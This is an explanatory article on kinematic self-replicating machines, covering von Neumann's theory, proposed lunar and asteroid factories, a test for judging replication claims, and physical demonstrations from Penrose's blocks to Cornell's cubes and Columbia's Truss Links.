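# Self-replicating machines and the lunar or asteroid factory: how far demonstrations go towards full autonomy

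## What a self-replicating machine is, and where the factory idea came from

A kinematic self-replicating machine is a physical machine, or a factory of machines, that builds a working copy of itself. The word "kinematic", which refers to motion, distinguishes it from computer programs that copy themselves and from simulated machines made of patterns on a grid. Engineers have proposed such machines mainly for the Moon and the asteroids, where keeping people and sending cargo are expensive. In principle, a single delivery could grow into a large industry using local rock and sunlight. The theory dates from the late 1940s, and several teams have designed whole factories on paper, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials without help. Each working demonstration has covered only part of the process.

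By 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann had answered two of the usual objections to self-replicating machines, which many people at first think are impossible. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes both. The first is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but cars cannot make an assembly line. The second is that a machine seems to need a description of itself in order to copy itself. Because that description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

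### A machine in a store of parts

Von Neumann described his self-reproducing machine to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in June 1948, and in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He died in 1957 with the work unfinished. Arthur Burks edited it, filling gaps from the notes and memories of people who had attended, and it was published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

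Von Neumann began the lectures with a contradiction. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, and any machine that makes another must hold a full description of it as well as the rules for building it, which suggests that each generation has to be simpler than the last. He concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to make another at least as complicated as itself, and that with fewer parts it can make only simpler ones. He had no good estimate of this number, but thought it ran into the millions for the simple parts he had in mind.

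His imagined machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks's reconstruction of the 1948 lectures lists eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One passes a signal on if either of its two inputs is active, another only if both are, and a third only if the first input is active and the second is not. The fourth produces its own signals. The other four are mechanical: a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal, a part that welds two others together, and a part that cuts them apart. The machine identifies parts by touch, testing each one that drifts against its two protruding probes. A signalling part transmits a pulse, a girder does not, and a muscle shortens.

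What a self-replicating machine demonstrates depends on how much its parts can already do. Von Neumann warned that with parts too large "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", while with parts as small as atoms the problem becomes one of physics and has nothing to do with organisation. He knew of no rigorous rule for choosing between the extremes, only common sense. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that only has to plug a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson built a self-reproducing system on a model railway. Two coupled cars on a siding picked out suitable cars as they passed on the main track and switched them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The system worked, but each car already carried most of the machinery it needed. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of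 self-replicators, records that Jacobson described such models as "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things.

Von Neumann said that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how to make them. He also put off the question of fuel. Burks called the model "kinematic" because it deals with moving, positioning, joining and cutting, and ignores force and energy. The design also has no means of repair.

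### One copying cycle

The machine has four components. The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine, gathers the parts and builds that machine, consuming the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns a description into two identical ones. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The last component is the description itself, a chain of girders in which a side piece at a joint stands for one and a bare joint for zero. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X.

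He had considered doing without the chain. A machine tool could examine an object, list its parts and their connections, and build another, so a tool applied to itself would build its own copy. But the tool would still have to produce a description, and the parts of a real machine connect in every direction, which makes it hard even to keep track of the ones already examined. A chain is easy to copy because each link leads to only one next link.

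Now let the chain describe the machine that carries it. The cycle runs as follows.

1. At the start there is one machine, A + B + C, with its chain φ(A + B + C) attached.
2. C switches on B, which turns the one chain into two.
3. C switches on A, which follows one of the chains link by link, picks up parts and builds a second A + B + C. This consumes the chain.
4. C ties the remaining chain to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

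The offspring now has everything its parent had at the start. The parent, though, has no chain left and cannot repeat the performance. Burks pointed out the remedy, which is for B to make three copies instead of two: A consumes one, the offspring leaves with another, and the parent keeps the third. Only then does one complete machine become two complete machines, each able to go again. (Freitas and Gilbreath describe the cycle with the building first and the copying afterwards; the logic is the same.)

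The cycle avoids an endless regress by using the description chain in two ways. In step 2, B copies the chain without interpreting it, and in step 3, A follows it as instructions. The chain has to describe A, B and C but not itself, because the offspring gets its chain from the copier, B, rather than from the constructor, A. If A had to build the chain too, the chain would have to include a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on.

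Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that molecular biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells, though the match is not exact. Ribosomes and their supporting machinery correspond to the constructor, and the enzyme DNA polymerase corresponds to the copier. The cell both interprets its DNA and copies it without interpreting it.

The scheme became interesting to industry because it could be extended to make other machines. If the chain describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, the same cycle yields both a copy of the parent and a D. A replicator that made only replicators would be of little use. Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote the 2004 book, argued that the value lies in being able to make almost anything to order, and that self-copying is a way to make this cheap.

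### From logic to industry

Von Neumann later moved to a more abstract model, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, because it was better suited to proof. Others took up the half of the problem he had set aside.

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would draw its materials from air, water and soil and its energy from sunlight, make its own parts, and then assemble them as von Neumann's machine did. He considered the logic settled and the chemical engineering the hard part. With luck, he thought, the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million. A year later the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described a workshop with enough different machine tools to reproduce every machine in it, and asked how simple such a workshop could be and still grow into a complete industrial plant.

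In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson published thought experiments in which replicating machines transform deserts on Earth and make other planets habitable. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, recounts that he was struck by the appearance of getting "something for nothing" once the first machine is running, and wondered whether it would upset economists' conventional wisdom.

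In NASA's 1980 summer study, a team on replicating systems led by Richard Laing turned these ideas into an outline design for a lunar factory that would grow from a delivered "seed" and then build more factories. NASA did not take the project forward. Robert Freitas, who took part in the study and co-edited its report, later co-wrote the 2004 survey with Merkle. It remains one of the fullest accounts of physical replicators. Engineers were still presenting versions of the factory proposal at space conferences in 2024.

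### One machine or many

The NASA team took a hint from von Neumann's remark that A, B and C can reproduce together but not alone. Freitas and Merkle explain that this led to two models of replication. In "unit replication", a single machine makes another like itself, as a bacterium does, and both can then repeat the process. In "unit growth", a population of specialised machines, none able to copy itself, can together make every machine in the population. For example, a furnace makes metal, other machines shape the metal into parts for a new furnace, and still others assemble the parts.

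A lunar or asteroid factory would most naturally follow the factory model, in which replication is judged by what the whole set of machines can make. A lathe need not be able to make another lathe, provided that the set can. A printer that makes most of a printer's parts has not replicated if something outside the set must supply the rest or assemble the parts. A factory can also grow one machine at a time, adding a furnace one month and a digging machine the next, so its capacity rises well before a second complete factory exists.

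### Closure and outside help

The problem of closure is whether a set of machines can make every machine in the set. Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether the system can provide itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Usually it can provide only some of them, so it is useful to treat closure as the proportion of a copy's needs that the system supplies itself. Freitas and Merkle divide the problem into matter, energy and information, where information covers both the plans and the control of the work.

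These measures can differ widely, as when a small machine shop with a foundry makes a lathe. The shop can cast the heavy iron bed, turn the spindle and cut the screws and gears, but it buys the motor, ball bearings and electronics. It might well make nine-tenths of the lathe by mass. Its share by number of parts or by value could be much lower, because the bought items are light, intricate and costly. If the power comes from the grid, the shop supplies none of its own energy. The machines also supply little of the control, because a machinist reads the drawings, sets up the tools, fits the pieces together and finds out why the new spindle wobbles.

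Imported parts are components that a system cannot make for itself. Engineers often call them vitamins, after vitamin C, which humans must get from food but most other vertebrates can make. For large machines, the obvious candidates are microchips, bearings and precision instruments.

Replication is assisted when people or outside industry supply manufactured parts, guidance, repair or decisions. Autonomous replication needs no outside parts, guidance or repair. The system still takes in raw materials and energy from its surroundings, such as ore and sunlight, but it finds and handles them itself.

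The best evidence that full material closure is possible comes from ordinary industry. Freitas and Merkle quote a writer named Friedman, who observed that all the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, because the existing ones had to come from somewhere. They also describe Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which took in iron ore, limestone, coal and rubber and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. River Rouge is weaker evidence because it produced cars and tractors rather than a copy of itself. The national example shows that a set of machines can reproduce itself when people run it, but not how small such a set could be or whether it could work without people.

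Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing system self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether or not humans control it. That use of the word is defensible, but it puts a factory with thousands of operators in the same category as one with none. In the terms used above, the factory with operators is a case of assisted replication. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as an example of full control without people, since they spread with nobody directing them. However, a virus copies itself inside hardware that others have built and powered, and it doesn't have to handle mechanical faults such as a blunt tool or a jammed conveyor.

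### Why doubling matters

If a factory can build a copy of itself in a year, and only the original builds, there are 11 factories after ten years. If every copy also builds, the number doubles each year and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This growth is the appeal of self-replication in space, where the first delivery is the expensive one. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, argues that the cost of launching a single unit is spread over all its descendants.

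The time each doubling takes matters as much as the number of doublings. In 1956 Moore proposed, as a minimum standard, that a population of his artificial plants should double faster than money does at compound interest. At 5 per cent a year money doubles in about 14 years, so a machine that took 20 years to double would be a worse investment than a savings account at that rate.

Outside help must also grow with the number of factories. If each new factory needs five tonnes of imported parts, the first copy is easy to supply, but the tenth round of building adds 512 factories and requires 2,560 tonnes. If each factory also needs ten operators, the 1,024 factories that exist after that round need 10,240 operators.

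## How to test a claim that a machine replicates itself

A claim of self-replication means little without a list of what the machine started with. According to Freitas and Merkle, a machine could start from a hot plasma of loose atoms, from blocks of pure elements, from rolled bars, sheets and wire, from finished gears and levers, or from whole motors, gearboxes and computer chips. They count it as self-replicating in every case, provided that it produces a copy of itself, and they consider it a fallacy to reserve the term for machines that start from disordered raw matter.

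### Why self-replication is a matter of degree

This definition is so broad that a robot that only pressed the last button on an otherwise finished copy of itself would count as a replicator. Freitas and Merkle accept the NASA study's fuse-fitting robot as a replicator, and note only that robots delivered 99.99 per cent complete might be expensive to make.

Arthur Burks, von Neumann's editor, wanted to rule out trivial cases by requiring some minimum complexity. He suggested that a self-reproducing machine should also be a Turing machine, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation. Freitas and Merkle report that the computer scientist Christopher Langton rejected this requirement because nobody has shown that any living thing meets it, so it would exclude all living things along with the trivial cases.

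Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, treats the difference between a robot and a bacterium as one of degree. Like robots, bacteria start from ready-made parts, taking in amino acids, sugars and other complex molecules, and they need plenty of water. But a bacterium may be millions of times as complex as the parts it is built from, while he puts the ratio for the physical replicators that existed by 2022 at perhaps tens or hundreds.

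A replicator can lose many of its abilities when its surroundings supply what it needs, as an experiment from the mid-1960s showed. The microbiologist Sol Spiegelman kept the RNA of a virus, a strand of 4,500 nucleotides, in a test tube with a constant supply of free nucleotides and the enzyme that copies the RNA. Within seventy generations, Freitas and Merkle recount, strands of only 220 nucleotides had replaced all the others. These multiplied very fast, but they could no longer produce the enzyme or the virus's coat, and they could not survive outside the tube. An engineer can likewise make a machine copy itself faster by supplying more complex parts, so a short copying time is not in itself a sign of progress.

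### The test

The test has eight questions. It starts with the inputs because a machine supplied with largely ready-made inputs can easily pass the later questions. For example, a machine that only has to join two finished halves can readily do so without human control.

1. What parts does the machine receive, and how complex are they? List every kind of part and look inside the most complicated one. A module with a microprocessor in it depends on a chip factory, however simple it is to pick up and attach.
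2. What do the surroundings supply? Tracks, feeders, jigs, mains power and a level floor all count. Freitas and Merkle mention early remote-controlled robots made of Lego, which needed fixtures around them to help fit the parts together. The copy will need such fixtures too, and somebody or something has to provide them.
3. Who decides and steers? A person may drive the machine by remote control, start each step, or step in only when something goes wrong. Count the interventions.
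4. Who makes the parts? If outside industry makes some of them, give the closure by mass, by number of parts and by value. Freitas and Merkle also count "vitamin processes", which are operations that a system needs but cannot perform. A workshop that cuts its own gears but sends them away for hardening depends on one.
5. Where do the materials and energy come from? Raw soil is very different from purified powder or wire, and sunlight from a charged battery. Freitas and Merkle compare a part's share of the surroundings with its share of the machine, and the same sum works for a material. If it makes up 1 per cent of the surroundings by volume and 10 per cent of the machine, the ratio is 0.1, and the machine must work through at least ten times its own volume to get enough.
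6. Has a copy made a copy? It should do so with no more help than the original had. A copy that looks finished may lack its program, or may be too inaccurate to build anything.
7. How many trials did the builders run, and how many failed? A film of one success gives no failure rate, and small errors add up. If copying takes 100 steps, each step works 99 times in 100, and nothing corrects a mistake, only about 37 attempts in 100 will produce a copy.
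8. Who repairs the machine and its copies? A person who straightens a bent arm between runs has repaired the machine, even if nobody touches it while it works.

The question about control has two parts, which Freitas and Merkle treat separately. The first is whether a machine carries its instructions on board or receives them by broadcast, and the second is how many of the decisions people make. One machine might receive every instruction by radio from a distant computer with no person involved, while another might carry its whole program but wait for a technician to approve each step.

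The engineer Evan Malone asked whether a factory is more self-replicating if people carry out operations that an AI commands, or if people command operations that robots carry out. Both factories rely on assisted replication, because each copy needs more people, as workers in the first and as supervisors in the second.

### Comparing the parts with the whole

Several researchers have tried to quantify aspects of self-replication. Chirikjian defines its degree as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of a part, but leaves open how to measure complexity. One can count solid pieces, add up the operations or energy needed to make something, or measure the length of the computer program that produces it, and each method gives a different figure. Adding up the complexity of the parts may also understate that of the whole, since a gearbox does things that a heap of gears does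 not, and fitting the gears together takes precise work.

The choice of which part to divide by matters just as much. Suppose a robot has 1,000 elements, of which 901 arrive as a ready-made body and 99 as loose screws. Its 100 parts have an average complexity of 10, so the robot is 100 times as complex as its average part. A robot assembled from 100 parts of 10 elements each gets the same result, although hardly any of it arrived ready-made. If we divide by the most complicated part instead, the robot with the ready-made body scores about 1.1 and the other still scores 100. Chirikjian recommends this method when parts differ widely. Freitas and Merkle suggest a similar ratio, based on the length of the descriptions, as a test of triviality, but they divide by the average part, so adding simple parts such as screws can inflate their ratio too.

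Lee, Moses and Chirikjian had earlier proposed a formula that also depends on how evenly the complexity is spread. Jones and Straub (2017), in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, give it as follows:

Degree of self-replication = (Cmin ÷ Cmax) × (Ctotal ÷ Cave) × (1 ÷ Cave)

Cmin and Cmax are the complexities of the simplest and the most complex module, Ctotal is the total complexity of all the modules, and Cave is the mean complexity per module.

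A robot might have four modules that contain 2, 3, 3 and 4 working elements, such as motors and switches. The total is 12 and the mean is 3, so the degree is (2/4) × (12/3) × (1/3), or about 0.67. If the same 12 elements arrive as 12 separate parts, the degree rises to 1 × 12 × 1 = 12. If they arrive as a finished body of 11 elements and a separate fuse, it falls to (1/11) × (12/6) × (1/6), or about 0.03.

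That order is sensible, but the formula can also give misleading scores. A robot made of four modules with four elements each scores exactly 1. If one of those modules arrives as four loose elements instead, the robot has more assembly to do and its task is otherwise no easier, yet its score drops to about 0.77 because the parts no longer have equal numbers of elements. Like the simpler ratios, the formula also doesn't account for who makes the parts, who steers the robot, or what the surroundings supply.

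Chirikjian uses entropy to measure one feature of the surroundings, the disorder of the parts. If a part can lie in any of n positions with equal probability, its entropy is log₂ n bits. Ten parts that can each lie independently in eight positions have a total entropy of 30 bits. A feeder that holds every part in one known position reduces this to zero. Symmetry also lowers the entropy, because if each part works equally well after a half turn, its eight positions count as four and the total falls to 20 bits. Entropy can be used to compare a neat array with a jumbled heap, but it does not depend on what the parts are, so a heap of motors could have the same entropy as a heap of girders.

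Adams and Lipson propose another test, summarised by Freitas and Merkle. They compare an environment that starts with the machine to one that starts without it, and measure how much more common such machines later become in the first. A thing that would probably have appeared anyway gets a low score. The score therefore reflects what the machine causes, and it depends on the environment as well as the machine. The fuse-fitting robot would presumably still score well, since nothing else around it fits fuses.

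Freitas and Merkle's own map of replicator designs is much broader than any of these formulas. Its 137 properties, in 12 groups, cover inputs, structure, function and outputs, and include control autonomy and the source of control. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the map distinguishes more than 10⁷⁰ theoretical kinds of replicator. It is useful as a checklist, but it has no rule for weighing one property against another, so a reader with a full description of a machine still could not tell how close it was to autonomous replication.

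### The von Neumann threshold

A machine can also copy itself once and then produce steadily worse descendants. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, give each machine a "generation rank", which grades its ability to produce further machines. They prove that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, a problem that had troubled von Neumann. A machine can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain level, the von Neumann threshold. From this they derive the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the shortest possible description of such a machine in a given language.

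The theory has been applied to a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and picks up and places the components of another arm. A copy counts as successful if its components lie within a set tolerance. Because of the way the arm moves, errors can grow from one generation to the next until copying fails.

Early successes can mislead because errors can grow with each generation. Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerance is 1 mm, the original arm has an error of 0.2 mm, and each generation multiplies the error by 1.5. The first three generations pass, with errors of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.68 mm, but the fourth fails, with an error of 1.01 mm. In the simulation by Kabamba and colleagues, an arm that sensed its errors and corrected them by feedback did not degenerate. The thresholds they calculated agreed with the results both with and without correction. Chirikjian suggests that symmetrical parts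 could also help to reveal errors, much as a parity check does in data transmission.

The agreement supports the theory, but it comes from a simulation with ready-made components. The threshold also does not account for outside supply, so a fuse-fitting robot could in principle stay above it forever, as long as somebody kept delivering unfinished robots.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) distinguishes self-replication from processes such as red dye spreading through water. Its minimum condition is a bounded pattern that changes over time and gives rise to arbitrarily many copies, each of which behaves as the original did. The paper states this condition for cellular automata, the grids of cells that von Neumann used in his later work, where space and parts never run out. No physical machine could be tested for unlimited copying, but it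 is reasonable to require that a machine's copies behave like the original, and the most direct evidence of this is a copy that makes a copy itself.

### Penrose's blocks

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, described what Freitas and Merkle consider the first known physical demonstration of simple machine replication. The Penroses set out to avoid "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells", as Lionel wrote in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (Scientific American, 1959).

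The Penroses required a replicating structure to cause new structures of the same shape and size to form, by assembling simpler units from its surroundings. The same units must also be able to form more than one design, but the only design that assembles itself should be the one already present, which they called the seed. These conditions exclude ordinary chain reactions.

Their simplest device uses two kinds of block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber. The blocks stand in a row on a track, where they can slide but cannot pass one another. If someone shakes the track from side to side, the loose blocks collide without joining. If the row also includes a linked pair as a seed, the collisions link loose blocks into copies of that pair, so an AB seed produces more AB pairs and a BA seed produces more BA pairs.

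The machine's two blocks are very simple, but the pair is hardly more complex than one of them. Freitas and Merkle calculate that cutting the blocks to an accuracy of 1 per cent requires 7 bits for each coordinate of each corner. The blocks have 11 and 15 corners, with two coordinates per corner, so the pair needs 26 × 2 × 7 = 364 bits. Dividing this by the 210 bits of the more complex block gives a degree of about 1.7, on a scale where bacteria reach millions. The formula of Lee, Moses and Chirikjian gives 0.11 if one counts corners and 0.008 if one counts bits, so scores can be compared only when they use the same units.

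The device relies heavily on its surroundings. The track removes most of the disorder by keeping the blocks in line and facing the right way, and the shaking brings them together. The blocks' shapes hold all the instructions and no one steers individual blocks, so the device needs no outside control, although it has only one thing to do. The Penroses supplied every block, so the system makes none of its own parts, and it gathers no materials. All its energy comes from whoever or whatever shakes the track.

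The blocks do fairly well on generations, at least in principle, because each new pair is identical to the seed and can itself act as a seed while suitable loose blocks remain. To record a second generation, an observer would have to see a new pair, rather than the original, set off the next link-up. Freitas and Merkle give no count of runs or failures, but they report an independent repetition by Edward Moore, who had proposed the artificial living plant. Moore built an exact copy of the basic model and wrote in 1962 that it worked "with reasonable satisfaction". The blocks have no means of repair, so a person has to free or replace any that jam or break.

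Lionel Penrose later designed a version that could move in two dimensions. Its seed consists of two columns held together by two hooks. When a loose column joins one side, it releases one hook and sets a blocking device so that only one more column can attach. When that column arrives, it releases the other hook, and the group of four splits in the middle into two pairs. This version needs less from its surroundings because it has no track, but its parts are more complex. Each column has five blocks, along with springs, levers and ratchets, all of which someone has to make beforehand.

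### The scoring table

The table below turns the questions into a form for recording a claim. The makers of the parts go under "Parts". The results should stay in separate rows, because adding them up would let the blocks' freedom from human steering partly cancel out the fact that people made every piece. If a machine's builders give no figure, the entry should be "not reported", not zero.

| Item | What to record | Weakest result | Strongest result | Finding |
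|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Number and kinds of part; complexity of the most complicated; who makes each; closure by mass, number and value | People supply a nearly finished copy | The system makes every part | |
| Surroundings | Tracks, feeders, jigs and floor; how ordered the parts are | Fixtures hold every part in position | Natural terrain, with any fixtures made by the system | |
| Control | Where the instructions come from; number of human decisions and interventions | A person steers every movement | No human decisions | |
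| Materials | What enters the system, and in what state | Purified stock, ready to use | Raw soil or rock from the site | |
| Energy | The source, and who built the supply | Mains power or charged batteries | Ambient energy, collected by equipment the system makes | |
| Generations | Longest line in which each copy made the next | No working copy | Many generations with no loss of accuracy | |
| Trials | Number of runs; number of failures; the step at which each failed | One success, with failures not reported | Many runs, with every failure reported | |
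| Repair | Faults that occurred, and who found and fixed them | People do all repairs | The system repairs itself and its copies | |

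## Robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules

Most physical demonstrations of self-replication cover only the last step, assembly. The builders supply modules, ready-made units that often have their own motors and electronics, and a robot made of these modules assembles another like itself. Outside industry makes the motors, chips, magnets and batteries, so all these robots score poorly on parts and materials. They differ more in where the modules start and in who or what brings them together.

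### The Johns Hopkins robots

Around 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn, Gregory Chirikjian and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University built a Lego robot that assembled a copy of itself without human control, using four subsystems that people had already put together. The review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes how the original follows lines on the ground, detects the subsystems and joins them with magnets and shaped blocks into a fully functional robot.

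The robot needs no human decisions during the run, but its parts are nearly finished when it gets them. One of the four subsystems has to contain the controller, so one part is a complete small computer, already loaded with the same program as the original's. The robot therefore doesn't copy its own instructions, as the copier in von Neumann's design does. The lines also simplify navigation, because the robot can follow them to a subsystem without knowing its own position.

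In 2007 Kiju Lee and Chirikjian demonstrated a robot that replicated itself from simpler parts, but it still depended on help from its surroundings. In *Robotic Budding* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues group this robot with earlier work that relied on "structured, partially scaffolded environments".

Another robot from 2007 had no memory and assembled a copy of itself from seven subsystems. Leaving out memory reduces the need for imported chips, but a robot with no stored program can only react to what it meets, so its surroundings have to trigger each step in the right order.

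### Cubes on a powered floor

In the best-known demonstration of this kind, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams worked with Hod Lipson at Cornell University on robots made entirely of identical cubes (*Self-reproducing machines*, *Nature*, May 2005).

Each cube is about 10 cm wide and weighs 625 g. A diagonal cut divides it into halves, and a motor turns one half against the other, so a straight stack of cubes can bend through a right angle. Electromagnets let the cubes grip and release one another. Every cube has a microprocessor that stores each step of the replication sequence, and sensors that detect when a new cube has attached at one end. Plates in the floor supply the power.

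The original robot is a stack of four cubes. It bends to a feeding point, picks up the cube there, swings it to the building site and lets go, repeating this until a second stack of four is complete. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the original relies on movements by the unfinished copy to do this, and one difficulty in designing the cubes was stopping the structure from toppling as it moved.

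The whole process takes about two and a half minutes. According to the caption of the published photographs, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), it runs continuously and people intervene only to refill the two feeding points. The cubes therefore come closest to autonomy in their control. Their ability to cope with disordered surroundings is among their weakest points, because the program is a fixed list of movements that works only if each new cube sits in exactly the right place. The sensors detect a cube that has attached, but not one that lies a few centimetres out of place, so a badly placed cube would probably stop the process. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) also stresses that the robots depend on the table's power contacts and on experimenters to supply new cubes.

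The copying time of two and a half minutes covers joining four finished cubes but not making them. If every copy kept copying at the same rate, ten rounds would take 25 minutes and turn one robot into 1,024. They would need 4,092 new cubes with a total mass of about 2.6 tonnes, many more powered floors and feeding points, and people to refill the feeding points.

A copy has the same cubes and the same program as the original, so it should be able to make a further copy. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), an account of the group's later work, presents a line of several generations as an ideal that had not been shown. In that work a dispenser dropped the cubes into place. The group also used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to design self-copying robots in two dimensions. The algorithm first searched for a body that could reach the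 loose modules and place them correctly, and then for a sequence of movements that would assemble a copy. It found three robots that could make complete replicas of themselves.

Designing such sequences in three dimensions was still too difficult for the algorithm, so the engineers wrote them by hand. In both cases the sequence is worked out before the robot moves. Evolving it saves the designer some labour but doesn't help the robot cope with a misplaced cube.

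### Tiles that copy a string

Later in 2005, Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a system without feeding points or steering. Its parts are flat tiles that float on an air table, which has so little friction that shaking it makes them drift at random. The tiles come in two kinds, so a row of them can represent a string of ones and zeros. The loose tiles assemble only after someone adds a string for them to copy.

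Freitas and Merkle explain the copying logic using an earlier mechanical version that Griffith made from Lego and laser-cut acrylic. Each edge of a tile is either neutral or attractive, and a loose tile has only neutral edges.

1. An edge at one end of the original string becomes attractive. A loose tile of the matching kind drifts against it and latches on, while the shape of the other kind prevents it from fitting.
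2. The latching works as a switch. It opens the next position along the string, where another matching tile can attach.
3. As the copy grows from left to right, each new tile joins its neighbour in the copy, and the older bonds to the original let go. At any moment only the newest tile ties the two strings together.
4. When the last tile is in place, the strings separate, and each is ready to start again.

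Each tile responds only to its neighbours, and five internal states are enough for a string of any length. Freitas and Merkle show the mechanical tiles copying a string of two tiles.

The 2005 tiles used electronics to imitate such a mechanism. Levine (2005), in *Machines making other machines*, describes how sensors on each tile identify its neighbours and a small program determines which ones to hold. *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* divides the process into recognition, in which two suitable tiles collide and latch, and correction, in which wrongly joined tiles separate. Without correction, a wrong tile would become part of the pattern for every later copy.

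Each copy of a string is itself a pattern for more, so the number of strings can in principle grow exponentially, but the supply of tiles soon runs out. The review *Toward Growing Robots* lists a maximum of 30 tiles, each 5 cm square and 1.5 cm thick, with its own energy on board. With 30 tiles, a string of five could make at most five copies.

The tiles and the cubes demonstrate different halves of von Neumann's scheme. The cubes act as his constructor because they build a working machine, but every cube already contains the instructions, and nothing copies them. The tiles act as his copier, passing on a pattern that the loose tiles did not contain, but the string they produce can only serve as a pattern. Griffith proposed that a copied string could afterwards fold into a useful shape, roughly as a protein does, and he worked out how a chain of square tiles could fold into any flat figure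 made of square pixels. He also pointed out that copying a solid object directly is harder because its inner parts are out of reach, so information about them would have to pass through the outer layers.

Griffith wanted the parts to be as simple as possible. He noted that a basic microcontroller costs less than a dollar, but that chips would still be a serious expense in an object with a million parts. At one cent each, they would cost $10,000. The electronic tiles did not meet his aim, since each had sensors and a programmable controller, but the copying logic uses little of that capacity.

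### Building blocks for robots and structures

The 2022 paper *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, by Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at MIT, describes robots that move like inchworms over a lattice of small blocks and are themselves made of such blocks. A robot can add blocks to a structure or use them to make another robot or a larger one. Part of the problem is deciding when it is worth building more robots before continuing with the structure.

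The regular lattice simplifies control, much as the feeding points do for the cubes, because a robot on a grid can track its position by counting steps. The blocks that move the robots contain ready-made motors and electronics, so this is still assisted replication.

Bray and Groß (2023), in *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems*, found that researchers working on self-assembling robots test their algorithms extensively in simulation but have tried only a small portion on real robots. The largest assembled structure of autonomous robots that Bray and Groß knew of had 1,824 modules, and it showed how difficult it is to scale up both hardware and software.

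### Robot metabolism

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory developed a module called the Truss Link. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a bar that can extend from 28 to 43 cm. It weighs 280 g and contains two motors, batteries and a small controller with Wi-Fi. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so two bars can connect at a wide range of angles without precise alignment. The materials for one link cost more than $200. Wyder and colleagues published the final paper in *Science Advances* in July 2025.

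The main experiment took place on a sloping, carpeted course 3.9 m long. Six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to make a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against a weighted cylinder to become a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a slope by more than 66.5 per cent.

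Columbia Engineering's press release, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, describes the links as having "self-assembled", but the paper states that an operator controlled them in all the physical experiments. The operator could use a keyboard to extend or contract chosen links, or to start a pre-programmed movement, such as crawling or toppling, which ran without feedback. The first joining of loose links, the folding, the pickup of the seventh link and the recovery after falls all depended on the operator.

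The two accounts differ because Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism in terms of physical work. A robot must grow without active physical support from outside machinery, and it may take in only energy, other robots and robot parts. The definition allows outside guidance, and a person decided nearly everything the links did, although they moved and joined under their own power.

The paper reports failures in unusual detail. The fold into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts to develop. During these attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth attempt. In another experiment, robots crawled off a ledge 30 cm high, broke apart and had to regain their shape. Some succeeded, but several attempts failed, sometimes because the links rolled away down the slope.

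To find out how much the operator contributed, the team also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat shape with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, partly because the links started close together, as they had in the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have done so with more runs, and that Truss Links could therefore grow even if they acted at random. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because no successes in 2,000 runs is compatible with any chance below about 1 in 670 per run, including a chance too small to matter. The physical successes can't be used to estimate that chance, because they depended on a practised operator.

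In the experiment closest to replication, one robot helped make another. A tetrahedral robot with a walking stick stood on a raised platform and lowered the stick through a slot. A three-link triangle and a three-link star crawled underneath and connected at one corner. The tetrahedral robot attached its stick to that corner and lifted it. The star's free ends then shuffled across to the triangle, and the six links became a tetrahedron. The new robot crawled away about ten minutes after the experiment began.

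Wyder and colleagues tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Operator mistakes, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused many of the failures. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

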